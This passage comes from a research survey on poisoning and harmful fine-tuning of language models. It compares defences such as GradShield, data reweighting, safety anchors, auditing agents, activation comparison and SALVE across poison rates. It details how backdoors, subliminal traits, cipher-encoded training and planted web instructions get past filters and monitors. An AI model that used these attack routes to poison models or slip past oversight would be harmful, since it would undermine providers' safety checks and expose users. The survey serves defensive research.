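These proofs cover simpler problems, such as estimating an average, and fine-tuning a language model doesn't meet their conditions. Defenders also can't use trusted data to choose between two candidates that behave the same on it, such as a backdoored model and a clean one when no trusted example contains the trigger. And if the attacker wrote all the training data, α may be zero, so even a very long list isn't guaranteed to contain a good answer.

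### What a 95 percent filter leaves behind

Suppose a filter doesn't depend on a clean majority at all. At every poison rate it catches 95 percent of the poisoned examples and wrongly drops 5 percent of the clean ones. On a set of 10,000 examples, it does this:

| Poison rate before | Poisoned examples before | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples left | Poison rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
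| 1% | 100 | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 8,550 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 4,750 | 5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 450 | 950 | 32% |

The filter divides the ratio of poisoned to clean examples by 19 in every row, but when 90 percent of the examples are poisoned, that ratio starts at nine to one. The number of poisoned examples that survive the filter matters as well as their share of the remaining data. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, so five would probably have no effect and 450 would be plenty.

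This filter would flag 86 percent of the examples in the last row, so a provider could refuse that file, just as it could refuse the malicious customer's undiluted file. A developer who needs the data and can get it only from the attacker would find it harder to refuse.

### GradShield

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, describe a filter for fine-tuning services that judges each example by what it would do to the model's safety. It works as follows:

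1. The provider fine-tunes the model on the customer's whole file and tests its safety. If it passes, the provider releases it without filtering.
2. If it fails, the provider goes back to the original model and scores every example.
3. The provider removes the examples with the highest scores, fine-tunes the original model again and repeats the tests, including one of whether the model has learned the customer's task.
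4. If the model still fails after a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the job.

The score relies on a harmful question that the original model refuses. Let S be how strongly the model prefers to begin its answer with "I", as in "I cannot", over "Sure". If u is the direction that training on an example subtracts from the weights, and ∇S is the direction that raises S fastest, then

harm score = u · ∇S

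A positive score means that training on the example would make the model more willing to comply. Scoring the whole file takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

To compute the score, the provider needs a safe starting model, at least one harmful question and a reliable safety test, but no clean examples of the customer's task. When the team scored examples with a model already trained on harmful data, the filter no longer separated good examples from bad.

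The researchers mixed dialogue summaries with harmful questions and answers in sets of 1,000, trained Llama-3.1-8B on them, and asked it 100 harmful questions. The attack success rate here is the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase:

| Poison rate | No defence | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
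| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

One round of GradShield did almost nothing when 90 percent of the examples were harmful. A plausible reason is that its cut-off depends on the file. GradShield fits either one or two bell curves to the scores. With two curves, it cuts between them. With one, it removes only scores more than two standard deviations above the average, which is about 2 percent of the file. If most examples are harmful, the average score is already typical of a harmful example. GradShield can therefore score individual examples without a mostly clean file, but its cut-off rule works better with one. The safety test reveals the failure, and the second round starts from a smaller set.

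The remaining 25 percent is still far above the original model's 4 percent, but filtering did almost no harm to the model's ability to write summaries. Its summary score was 0.51 after two rounds at 90 percent poison, the same as without filtering and up from 0.34 before any fine-tuning. About 100 clean summaries seem to have been enough for this improvement.

When the harm isn't visible in the text, scoring an example by its effect on the model works better than reading it. In a set with 1,000 summaries and 100 openly harmful examples, Meta's moderation model Llama Guard, which reads the text, cut attack success from 98 to 7 percent. When the 100 examples looked innocent but weakened refusals, Llama Guard cut attack success only from 75 to 53 percent, while GradShield, which scores examples by their effect, cut it to 1 percent. The fixed 95 percent in the arithmetic above is therefore too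 favourable to filters that read the text.

Hu and colleagues rightly exclude backdoors from their claims. A model with a well-hidden backdoor would pass the safety test in step 1, so the filtering would never start.

### Turning down the harmful examples

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which keeps every customer example but changes how much each one counts. It needs a trusted set of harmful questions with safe answers. The model trains on this set and the customer's file together, while the scheduler keeps adjusting the weight of each customer example.

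The adjustment depends on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example's answer. If sᵢ is the current weight of example i, ℓᵢ its loss and ℓ̄ the weighted average loss, the raw score behind the weight changes in proportion to

−sᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

Examples gain weight when their loss is below average and lose weight when it is above average. Training on the trusted answers keeps pushing the model towards refusing, so it tends to predict the harmful answers badly, which gives them a high loss.

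If one harmless example has a loss of 0.5 and nine harmful ones each have a loss of 3, all equally weighted, the average loss is 2.75. The harmless example is 2.25 below the average and gains weight quickly, while each harmful one is 0.25 above it and loses weight slowly. As the weights shift, the average falls towards 0.5, and the harmful examples lose weight faster. The rule still works when harmful examples outnumber harmless ones nine to one, because the trusted answers determine which group has the low loss.

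The team tested Llama 2 7B on training sets of 1,000 examples, which mixed film-review snippets to classify as positive or negative with harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The defended model gave harmful answers to between 1.1 and 1.8 percent of harmful questions at poison rates from 0 to 100 percent. Without the defence, the model gave harmful answers to 61.7 percent of them at a poison rate of only 20 percent. The defended model still classified 92.9 percent of the snippets correctly at a 90 percent poison rate. The main tests used 1,000 trusted pairs, but 100 pairs also kept the rate of harmful answers below 2 percent.

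At 100 percent poisoning, there were no harmless examples to favour, so the result presumably came mostly from the 1,000 safe answers. The film-review task is also easy, so accuracy on it is weak evidence about whether a customer could teach the model something difficult from a heavily poisoned file.

The scheduler depends on a conflict between the poison and the trusted answers. A training example that subtly favours Ronald Reagan, for instance, doesn't conflict with refusing to help build a weapon, so there is no clear reason why its loss would be high. The team didn't test that kind of attack.

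### Holding the safe behaviour in place

The provider can limit how much training changes the model instead of filtering the data. A common approach penalises the average loss on a set of safe answers, but this average can barely change even when the model gets much worse on a few of them. If 95 of 100 safe answers are as likely as before and the loss on each of the other five rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.1.

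Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of failures directly. They require that

(the share of trusted answers whose loss has risen by more than τ) ≤ α

with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05 in the main tests. A rise of 0.1 means that the model has become about a tenth less likely to give that answer. At each step, the method calculates the usual training update. If the update would take the model towards breaking the limit too quickly, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents it. (Since a count of failures has no useful gradient, the method uses a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the true share.) The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step, and the tests used 5,000 trusted pairs.

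On Qwen-3.5-4B with the film-review task, raising the poison rate from 5 to 50 percent increased the undefended model's rate of harmful answers from 42.5 to 54.6 percent. With the limit in place, the rate rose from 31.1 to 34 percent, about the same as the 35 percent before the poisoned fine-tuning. But for grade-school mathematics at 50 percent poison, the defended model solved only 26.7 percent of the problems, while the undefended model solved 63.3 percent.

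The defence preserves only the safety a model has when the poisoned training begins, and two of the three models had little. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 55.3 percent of the test questions as released, and to 78.6 percent after the researchers' own safety training. With the defence, the rate then stayed between 77.6 and 79.4 percent, which meets the constraint but leaves the model unsafe.

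Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, apply a restriction at a single place, the last vector the model computes before it chooses a word. If h is that vector and w is the vector for a particular word, then h · w determines how likely the word is. Before fine-tuning, the provider records h for a few harmful questions. During fine-tuning it minimises

task loss + λ × (average squared distance between the current and recorded h)

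with λ = 50. The trusted material is just a safe model and one to eight harmful questions, with no written answers.

With eight anchor questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.1 percent of the time at a 5 percent poison rate and 7.3 percent at 30 percent, compared with 67.9 and 74.3 percent without the defence. Even one anchor reduced the rate to about 6 percent. The team's explanation is that harmful questions on very different subjects produce similar final vectors, so keeping one vector from moving also keeps nearby ones from moving. The restriction was much less effective at layer 30 of the model's 32 layers, where it left 55.9 percent of answers harmful, compared with 5.8 percent at the last layer.

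This defence also worked against a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests, reducing harmful answers to triggered questions from 65.7 to 4.7 percent. It only has to keep the model refusing and doesn't need to find the poisoned examples. For the same reason, it shouldn't be expected to stop a backdoor that makes a model recommend a product or write in German. The tests went no higher than a poison rate of 30 percent, so most of the training examples were always clean.

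### Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine and Booster prepare the model before it is trained on customer data, and neither inspects that data. Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations, in the hope that the refusals will survive later changes. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and penalises the model for learning from it, which requires harmful examples.

Three of the teams above used these two defences for comparison, all with the film-review task and 1,000 examples. The last three columns give the percentage of harmful questions that got a harmful answer:

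| Tested by | Model | Poison rate | No defence | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (scheduler) | Llama 2 7B | 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| | | 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 67.9 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| | | 30% | 74.3 | 69.2 | 67.3 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | 5% | 42.5 | 57.5 | 46.4 |
| | | 50% | 54.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 |

At the same 5 percent poison rate, Booster looks excellent in the first test, weak in the second and harmful in the third. On Qwen-3.5-4B, Vaccine and Booster both did worse than no defence at every poison rate and on all three tasks. But on the other two models that Entesari and Fazlyab tested, with half of the data poisoned, they beat no defence in 10 of 12 comparisons, though often by only a few points. The Qwen result may be partly due to the set-up, because the models with Vaccine and Booster had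 20 passes of safety training and the undefended model had three.

The scheduler team also ran Booster at higher rates. Harmful answers reached 40.6 percent at a poison rate of 30 percent and 77.2 percent at 50 percent, then stayed at about that level up to 100 percent. It would be natural to conclude that Booster fails because of the poison rate, but another test from the same study casts doubt on that. There the team kept the rate at 10 percent and enlarged the file:

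| Harmful examples | Harmful answers, file of 1,000 | Harmful answers, 10% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8% (5% poison rate) | 3.8% (file of 500) |
| 100 | 8.3% (10% poison rate) | 8.3% (the same file) |
| 150 | 14.2% (15% poison rate) | 20.1% (file of 1,500) |
| 200 | 25.5% (20% poison rate) | 33.6% (file of 2,000) |

Booster got worse in both columns as the number of harmful examples grew. With 200 harmful examples, it did worse at the lower poison rate, where the file was larger. The standard recipe made 20 passes over the data, so the larger file also meant twice as many training steps. Booster seems to resist a limited amount of harmful training, which an attacker can exceed by training longer or by poisoning more of the file.

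### Harmful-only training on open weights

Once an attacker has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer filter the training data, reweight the examples or correct the training steps. Only defences built into the model before release, such as Vaccine and Booster, still apply. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six such defences against entirely harmful training data.

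The researchers applied the defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each version at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run trained the model on the same 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each run, they rated how useful the model's answers were to somebody with a harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the model four tests of general ability.

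In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average rise of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference by then. The attack often didn't reduce the model's ability. At the same learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama 2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

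Some of the 72 rises were very small, though, the smallest being 0.022. The clearest exception is a defence called VAA, which trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. On the model Zephyr-7B, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. However, VAA had already greatly reduced the model's ability, which scored 0.425 at release compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr.

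In other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but also less capable. On Qwen3-8B with VAA at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to what guessing would give on tests of this kind. An attacker who wants a capable assistant would have gained little. Some defences, such as CTRAP, are meant to make harmful training ruin the model in this way. But on Zephyr, the CTRAP-protected model's ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501 as its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

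Every run used a poison rate of 100 percent, so these runs can't show how a high rate differs from a lower one. The amount of training changed during each run. In the first pass, more steps also meant more new harmful examples, but after that the model only repeated examples it had already seen. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, and they note that a longer attack might have broken VAA on Zephyr.

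Other experiments also suggest that training length matters. Lu and colleagues found that several defences let harmful answers rise above 30 percent within ten passes, while their own held for 50. In another test, they trained a model on harmful examples but kept its weights close to the original ones. Harmful answers rose from 8 to 73 percent between steps 60 and 600, even though the distance from the original weights hardly changed, because training had moved the weights to a harmful configuration at about the same distance.

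The sweeps of the poison rate fix the file size and the number of training passes, so the number of harmful examples rises with the rate. In the GradShield tests, attacks on the undefended model already succeeded 95 percent of the time with 10 percent poison, so raising the poison rate to 90 percent could add almost nothing. In the scheduler tests, where training did less damage at low rates, going from 5 to 20 percent poison nearly tripled the undefended model's harmful answers. A higher rate therefore adds most when training is too short or gentle for a small share of poison to remove the model's safety alone.

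A fine-tuning service can limit the number of training passes, but nobody can once the weights are public. Slowing down harmful training won't reliably solve this either. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of such defences with resources that grow only linearly.

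## What can be checked when none of the data is trusted?

Even when an attacker wrote every training example, the organization running the training usually has something the attacker did not write, such as the model from before training, a few hundred answers from its own staff, or a record of where the data came from. Comparing the data or the trained model with one of these can expose an attack, and does not require most of the training data to be clean.

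### Auditing the trained model

A fine-tuning provider has the customer's training file, the tuned model and the original model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an auditing agent, a language model that can read examples, question both models, run tests and write code. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider could block any job that reached a chosen score.

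The team audited eight attacks and five honest jobs on OpenAI's GPT models, 20 times each. None of the attack files contained examples that looked harmful on their own. One file was only 1 percent adversarial, and another held number sequences from a misaligned teacher. The table shows how many audits of attacks ended in a correct warning:

| What the auditor could use | With no false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
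|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training file | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The file, questions, and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole file and a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning the models without reading the training file caught almost nothing, because many of them misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way. The auditor can find clues to that way of prompting in the training file. In one attack, the harmful examples were written in a cipher. The auditor learned the cipher from three examples, used it to make a harmful request, and decoded the tuned model's harmful reply. The original model could not understand the same message.

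The best result, 56.2 percent, depends on allowing one false alarm. The team ran only 100 audits of honest jobs with each set of tools, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. If the provider tolerates none, the auditor with the most tools catches 6.2 percent of attacks. Repeating the audit seems to help. With only the file and questions, a single audit caught 5.6 percent of attacks without a false alarm, while a lead auditor that reviewed ten such audits caught 49.4 percent.

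A 1 percent false-alarm rate could still be a heavy burden. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are malicious. The auditor would catch about six of them and flag about 100 honest customers. (Some of those flags would have a basis. One of the honest jobs taught a model Kashmiri, and the result sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very coherent.)

The auditor did worst on the numbers from the misaligned teacher. When it caught that attack, it was often because it mistook an instruction to give "just the numbers" for a trick to disable the model's safety training, tried the phrase, and got harmful answers from the model. The method also assumes the original model is harmless, so it can't find a trait that was there before the fine-tuning.

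An audit may miss a trait if it doesn't recreate the conditions of training. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen students tended to lose their preference when given a ChatGPT system prompt or no system prompt. An auditor who doesn't know which prompt the training used should try several. The type of question matters too, since direct questions exposed the Phantom Transfer students better than a long automated interview did.

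### Reading the trace in a model's activations

A model that gives nothing away in its answers may still differ internally from the original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they calculated

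δ = average of (tuned model's activation − original model's activation)

at the middle layer. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one passage and keeps any shift that all the passages share. Suppose training adds 2 units in a "cat" direction on every passage, while other differences between the models vary at random by about 10 units. On a single passage, nobody could see the shift. Over 10,000 passages, the random part of the average shrinks to about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, and the shift of 2 stands out.

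The team translated δ into the words it most resembled. They also added δ to the tuned model's activations as it generated text, which exaggerated the effects of training. One Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When δ was added and the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing "a cozy cat coffee".

A GPT-5 agent used these clues to work out what each of 33 models had learned, without seeing any training data. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become misaligned through training on bad advice, six had learned to play a word-guessing game, and one had learned to express a love of cats. With the clues and five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. With 50 questions and no clues, it identified the subject for 39 percent. It discovered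 the love of cats from the clues alone, without asking that model any questions.

The 91 percent figure is based on a lenient standard. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to recognise that the training concerned baking. It got most of the details right for 30 percent of the models with the clues and 1 percent without them.

The trace also faded when the team mixed in ordinary data. They kept 40,000 documents that taught false facts and added ordinary web text, so the count of false documents never changed:

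| Web text added | Share of documents teaching false facts | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 91% | Much weaker; gone in Llama-3.2-1B |
| 40,000 | 50% | The agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the mark for naming the subject |
| 80,000 | 33% | Steered text about as unrelated to the training as ordinary text |

The Llama model also learned the false facts less well as the web text increased. This drop was much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models, so diluting the data hid most of the evidence while those models still learned most of the false facts.

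A detector tested only on models trained purely on poison may look much better than it would in practice, because such models are the easiest to read. Every example pushes them the same way. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting to whatever the examples have in common. Removing it from Qwen and Llama models made them worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace. A compromised generator that answers 50,000 varied prompts might be closer to that case than to the cat numbers. The attacker may have another reason to mix in clean data, since it made some backdoors stronger in the German-language experiments.

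The comparison works only after training. Hadley and Gultepe tried to find the trait earlier by running the untrained model on 512 examples of subliminal data and 512 ordinary number sequences. The model's activations showed no sign of the animal. For teachers altered with steering vectors, the gradients (the changes that training on the data would make to the model) did point towards the animal, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. But the researchers could recognise that direction only because they already knew which animal to look for. For teachers that got their preference from a system prompt, the gradients showed no sign of the animal either.

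### Finding a prompt that explains the dataset

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, published in September 2026, describes SALVE, a tool for naming the trait a dataset would teach a student before training the student. SALVE searches for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to write the dataset. If that prompt describes a love of cats, the dataset probably teaches that trait.

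The theory covers a teacher that is the same model under a secret system prompt. With any other prompt s, the model's average loss on the teacher's answers is

loss(s) = constant + average KL divergence from the model with the secret prompt to the model with s

The divergence is zero for the secret prompt itself, so no other prompt can explain the data better. The difficulty is finding it among all possible texts. SALVE does this in three steps:

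1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them to fit the dataset, leaving the model's weights alone. The vectors don't have to correspond to any words.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time, trying 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts and keeping the four that best predict a sample of 256 examples.

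SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teachers. An earlier method that also turns vectors into words succeeded in 7 runs. Seven methods of other kinds never succeeded, including one that showed examples from the data to GPT-5.4-mini and asked it to propose prompts. SALVE's prompts closed about three-quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt (0.516) and the true prompt (0.410).

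In the dilution test, the team replaced part of each 10,000-example dataset with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased teacher. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same poison level at which students began to prefer it, so on these datasets it seldom missed a mixture with enough poison to affect students. The test covered four animals and one model, with four runs of SALVE on each mixture.

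SALVE also named animals in datasets that had almost no effect on Llama students. The same datasets did change Llama students when the team trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors, or added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. The detections were therefore not necessarily false alarms, since data that is harmless under one training recipe may be harmful under another.

The tool was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, the search tried a prompt that named the animal, then rejected that prompt for one that fitted better. A single prompt can describe only the strongest effects of a dataset. For ordinary instruction data, the best fit might be a request for short answers, even if the answers also carried a hidden preference.

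*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also reports a test on real preference data, which is closer to what a vendor sells. The team used a model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs so that training on them would make a student sycophantic or misaligned. For almost every student model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which another model could guess the trait. With randomly chosen pairs, this almost never happened. The prompts can contain nonsense, though. One included both a promise only to compliment people and the description "very judgmental about carbs", so a reviewer would have to decide which part to believe.

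SALVE needs the model's weights, so a provider can use it on a customer's file, but someone who trains a closed model through an API can't.

### Trusted answers, second teachers and private prompts

A developer can ask its own experts to answer some of the prompts and compare their answers with the supplier's. Defences such as the Bayesian Data Scheduler worked with as few as 100 trusted answers, but those answers only trained the model to refuse, so they would not help with a wrong drug dose. Trusted data has to cover the subject where the harm might occur, and a firm that could easily write such data would have had less reason to buy training data.

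The reference data also has to come from someone other than the supplier of the training data. Agencies from eight countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), updated their advice on AI supply chains in March 2026. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, points out that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is poisoned too. A buyer who gets training data and test questions from the same vendor has this problem.

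A developer without experts can use a second, independent teacher, for example by mixing the two teachers' answers. Mixing can weaken a general preference, but if the bad teacher carries a backdoor, the good teacher's closely matching answers might strengthen it, as the clean number sequences did for the German backdoor. Mixing is therefore risky unless the developer knows what sort of attack to expect.

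It is safer to train a separate student on each teacher's answers and compare the students. If one names Reagan as its favourite leader half the time and the other never does, the developer knows what to investigate. If they recommend different drugs, the developer needs a doctor or a third teacher to tell which is wrong. This takes at least twice as much generation and training, and NCSC-NZ accepts that such comparisons may not be practical for lower-risk systems. The teachers may also be less independent than they look, since many open datasets contain answers from the same few models.

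The developer can write its own prompts much more cheaply than the answers. Doing so mainly helps against backdoors with rare triggers, as in the distillation experiments. Private prompts may also cover the subject less thoroughly than a large public collection.

### Signatures, records and sampling

Official advice on poisoned data relies heavily on provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends three main measures:

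- A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.
- A digital signature on the original and on every revision, by the person who made the change. The advice explicitly includes data for fine-tuning and human-feedback training.
- A signed log that people can add to but not edit. If the log fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for changes.

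These measures would catch an intruder who altered a vendor's delivery after the vendor signed it, but not a vendor that poisoned the data before signing it. NCSC-NZ likewise notes that a matching hash doesn't reveal changes made before publication. The NSA guidance also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material. A hostile vendor could certify this falsely, but the buyer would then have a stronger legal claim.

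Some of the other advice assumes that most of the data is clean. The NSA guidance recommends removing statistical outliers and combining several models, because poison may reach only some of them. It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but says this works only if there are few poisoned examples. A buyer with one vendor can't count on any of these conditions. The 2026 update says attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but doesn't name a case.

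Records of which model generated which data are becoming more common. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what suppliers should disclose about an AI system. The list includes a hash, the sources, the labelling steps and the method behind any synthetic data for each dataset, and the models used to distil or fine-tune each model. The group says these disclosures alone aren't enough to secure the supply chain.

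The G7 list describes whole datasets, but a developer that generates data would benefit from recording, for every answer, which model wrote it, the hash of that model's weights and the system prompt. Checking the hash would reveal a tampered copy of the model, and checking the prompt would reveal an edited instruction. If the generator later turned out to be compromised, the developer could delete its answers and retrain. The log can't reveal a hostile host or a developer that built in the trait.

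Buyers can also demand audit rights in the contract, as NCSC-NZ suggests, and have independent experts check a random sample. If a fraction p of the delivery is poisoned and a reviewer recognises a fraction r of the poisoned examples they read, the chance of finding at least one in n examples is

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

The table shows how many examples a reviewer must read for a 95 percent chance:

| Poison rate | Reviewer recognises every poisoned example | Reviewer recognises one in ten |
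|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 1,497 |
| 100% | 1 | 29 |

Sampling works better as the poison rate rises, unlike a filter that looks for outliers. At 20 minutes per medical answer, a doctor would need about 50 hours to check 149 answers and about 500 hours to check 1,497. If the poison is unrecognisable, as in subliminal learning, reading more answers doesn't help.

### Limits on fine-tuning customers

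A provider can also restrict who tunes a model, how they tune it and where they use the result, whatever the training data contains.

Identity checks matter because an attacker can otherwise keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 56.2 percent chance of being caught, an attacker with five unconnected accounts would have a 94 percent chance of getting at least one model through. If the provider could link the accounts and ban their owner after the first detection, that chance would fall to 44 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because an auditor that misses an attack once will probably miss it again. The checks put off some honest customers and won't stop an attacker who uses a real company's account. They also miss an honest customer who uploads a poisoned dataset bought from somebody else. OpenAI now turns away all new customers, though apparently for commercial reasons.

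Limits on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data can force an attacker to use more poisoned examples, as a lower learning rate did in the backdoor experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker who writes the whole file can easily add more, so these limits help most when they make the attack easier to detect with another check. They also prevent honest customers from choosing the settings that suit their task.

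Keeping the tuned model on the provider's servers gives the provider another chance to catch the attack. A backdoored model may behave perfectly during an audit, but the attacker eventually has to use the trigger, and the provider can then see both the request and the answer. A monitor that reads only plain text could miss an exchange in cipher, and one of the ciphers Egler and colleagues tested looks like ordinary verse. If the provider keeps the training file, it could have the monitor learn the cipher from it, as the auditor in their study did. If customers can download the weights, they can run the model where the provider can't monitor it.

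### Which checks suit which attacker

In the table, a generator supplies only text, while a teacher also supplies its probabilities for each token.

| Check | Customer | Generator | Teacher | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit using the data and both models | The provider has everything it needs | Weak against subliminal traits | The text may contain no hint of the trigger | Subtle errors need an expert judge |
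| Activation comparison | The provider can do it, but a diluted file weakens it | Best for narrow datasets | The same, and a dormant backdoor may leave little trace | Best when the buyer trains only on that delivery |
| SALVE | The provider can run it before training | Closest to the main tests | Would search the text, not the recorded probabilities | Worked on most preference-data tests |
| Trusted answers or a second source | Useful for testing refusals, less so for the customer's own task | A second generator | A second teacher and private prompts | A second vendor or independent experts |
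| Provenance | Identifies the customer, who may be the attacker | Exposes a swapped model or an edited prompt | Exposes a tampered copy, not a hostile developer | Exposes changes after signing |
| Access limits | The main use | Control over who can edit the pipeline | Control over who can replace the teacher | Control over who can change a delivery |

Audits and activation comparisons both need an original model that the developer trusts. A small firm might download a base model and a teacher model from the same company and train the base model on the teacher's answers. If that company is hostile, the trait could already be in the base model, and a comparison of the model before and after training would show only what the training added.

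## Which poison rates should an experiment test?

The highest poison rate worth testing is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. That is 100 percent for a customer who writes the whole training file, but 2 percent for someone who contributes 2 percent of a public collection. Many experiments test one rate, or a narrow range, that doesn't fit the attacker they describe.

### What experiments use

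*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who poses as a data provider and supplies recordings of AI agents using websites and tools. The team assumes that this attacker controls only a small fraction of the recordings, though a real provider might supply all of them. In another scenario, the attacker plants instructions on web pages that a teacher agent visits while collecting training data. The team set the poison rates for this scenario at 5 and 2.3 percent, which may be realistic if the agent often visits the attacker's pages. A small number of poisoned recordings made agents leak confidential user information more than 80 percent of the time.

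*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests poison rates of 0.001 to 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, which suit its attacker, who plants messages in public online discussions. A model with 65 million parameters favored the planted side 58.3 percent of the time at the lowest rate and 73.9 percent at the highest, compared with 55.3 percent for a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the gap with the clean model from 3 to 1.8 percentage points at the lowest rate and from 18.6 to 7.4 at the highest.

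The table compares these two experiments with 15 others. The judgement in the last column is about the poison rate, not the quality of the work.

| Experiment | Attacker | Training examples | Poison rate | Poison count | Does the rate fit the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Fine-tuning customer | 10 | 100% | 10 | Yes, if nobody screens the file |
| Bowen and colleagues | Customer, among others | 5,000 | 0–2% | 0–100 | Only if somebody screens the file |
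| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Customer | 1,000 | 0–100% | 0–1,000 | Yes |
| GradShield | Customer | 1,000 | 10–90% | 100–900 | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Customer | 1,000 | 10% in the main tests, up to 30% | 100, up to 300 | In part; nothing above 30% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Customer | 1,000 | 5–50% | 50–500 | In part; nothing above 50% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Annotator | About 42,500 pairs | 0.5–5% | 212 to about 2,100 | The low end fits one annotator, the high end a vendor |
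| Souly and colleagues, German backdoor | Infiltrated contractor | 1,000–100,000 | Under 0.1% to 18% | Up to 180 | Yes, for one contractor among several |
| Furukawa and Oprea | One contributor | 5,140 | 2% | 100 | Yes |
| *PoisonForge* | Vendor or uploader of a public dataset | 1,010 | 1%, with a check at 2% | 10 | Too low to be an upper limit |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web pages | Owner of a website | 4,000 and 54,000 | 5% and 2.3% | 200 and 1,242 | Depends on how often the agent visits |
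| Draganov and colleagues | Someone who poisons a laboratory's instruction data | 52,000 | 100% in the main tests | 52,000 | Yes for a compromised generator, no for one contributor |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Publisher of a finished model | 795–3,181 clean, plus the poison | Up to 80% | 25–3,181 | Yes |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Holder of the weights | 9,000 | 100% | 9,000 | Yes |
| *Computational Propaganda* | People posting in public discussions | A pretraining corpus | 0.001–0.1% of tokens | Measured in tokens | Yes |
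| Clarke and colleagues, German numbers | None in particular | 30,000 | 0–100% | 0–30,000 | Covers every attacker |
| Minder and colleagues, dilution test | None | 40,000–120,000 | 33–100% | 40,000 | High, for a detector that must catch diluted attacks |

Fourteen of the 17 date from 2025 or 2026. Six of them involve a fine-tuning customer, who could choose any poison rate, but only three of the six include a file that is more than half poison.

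### Which way the errors run

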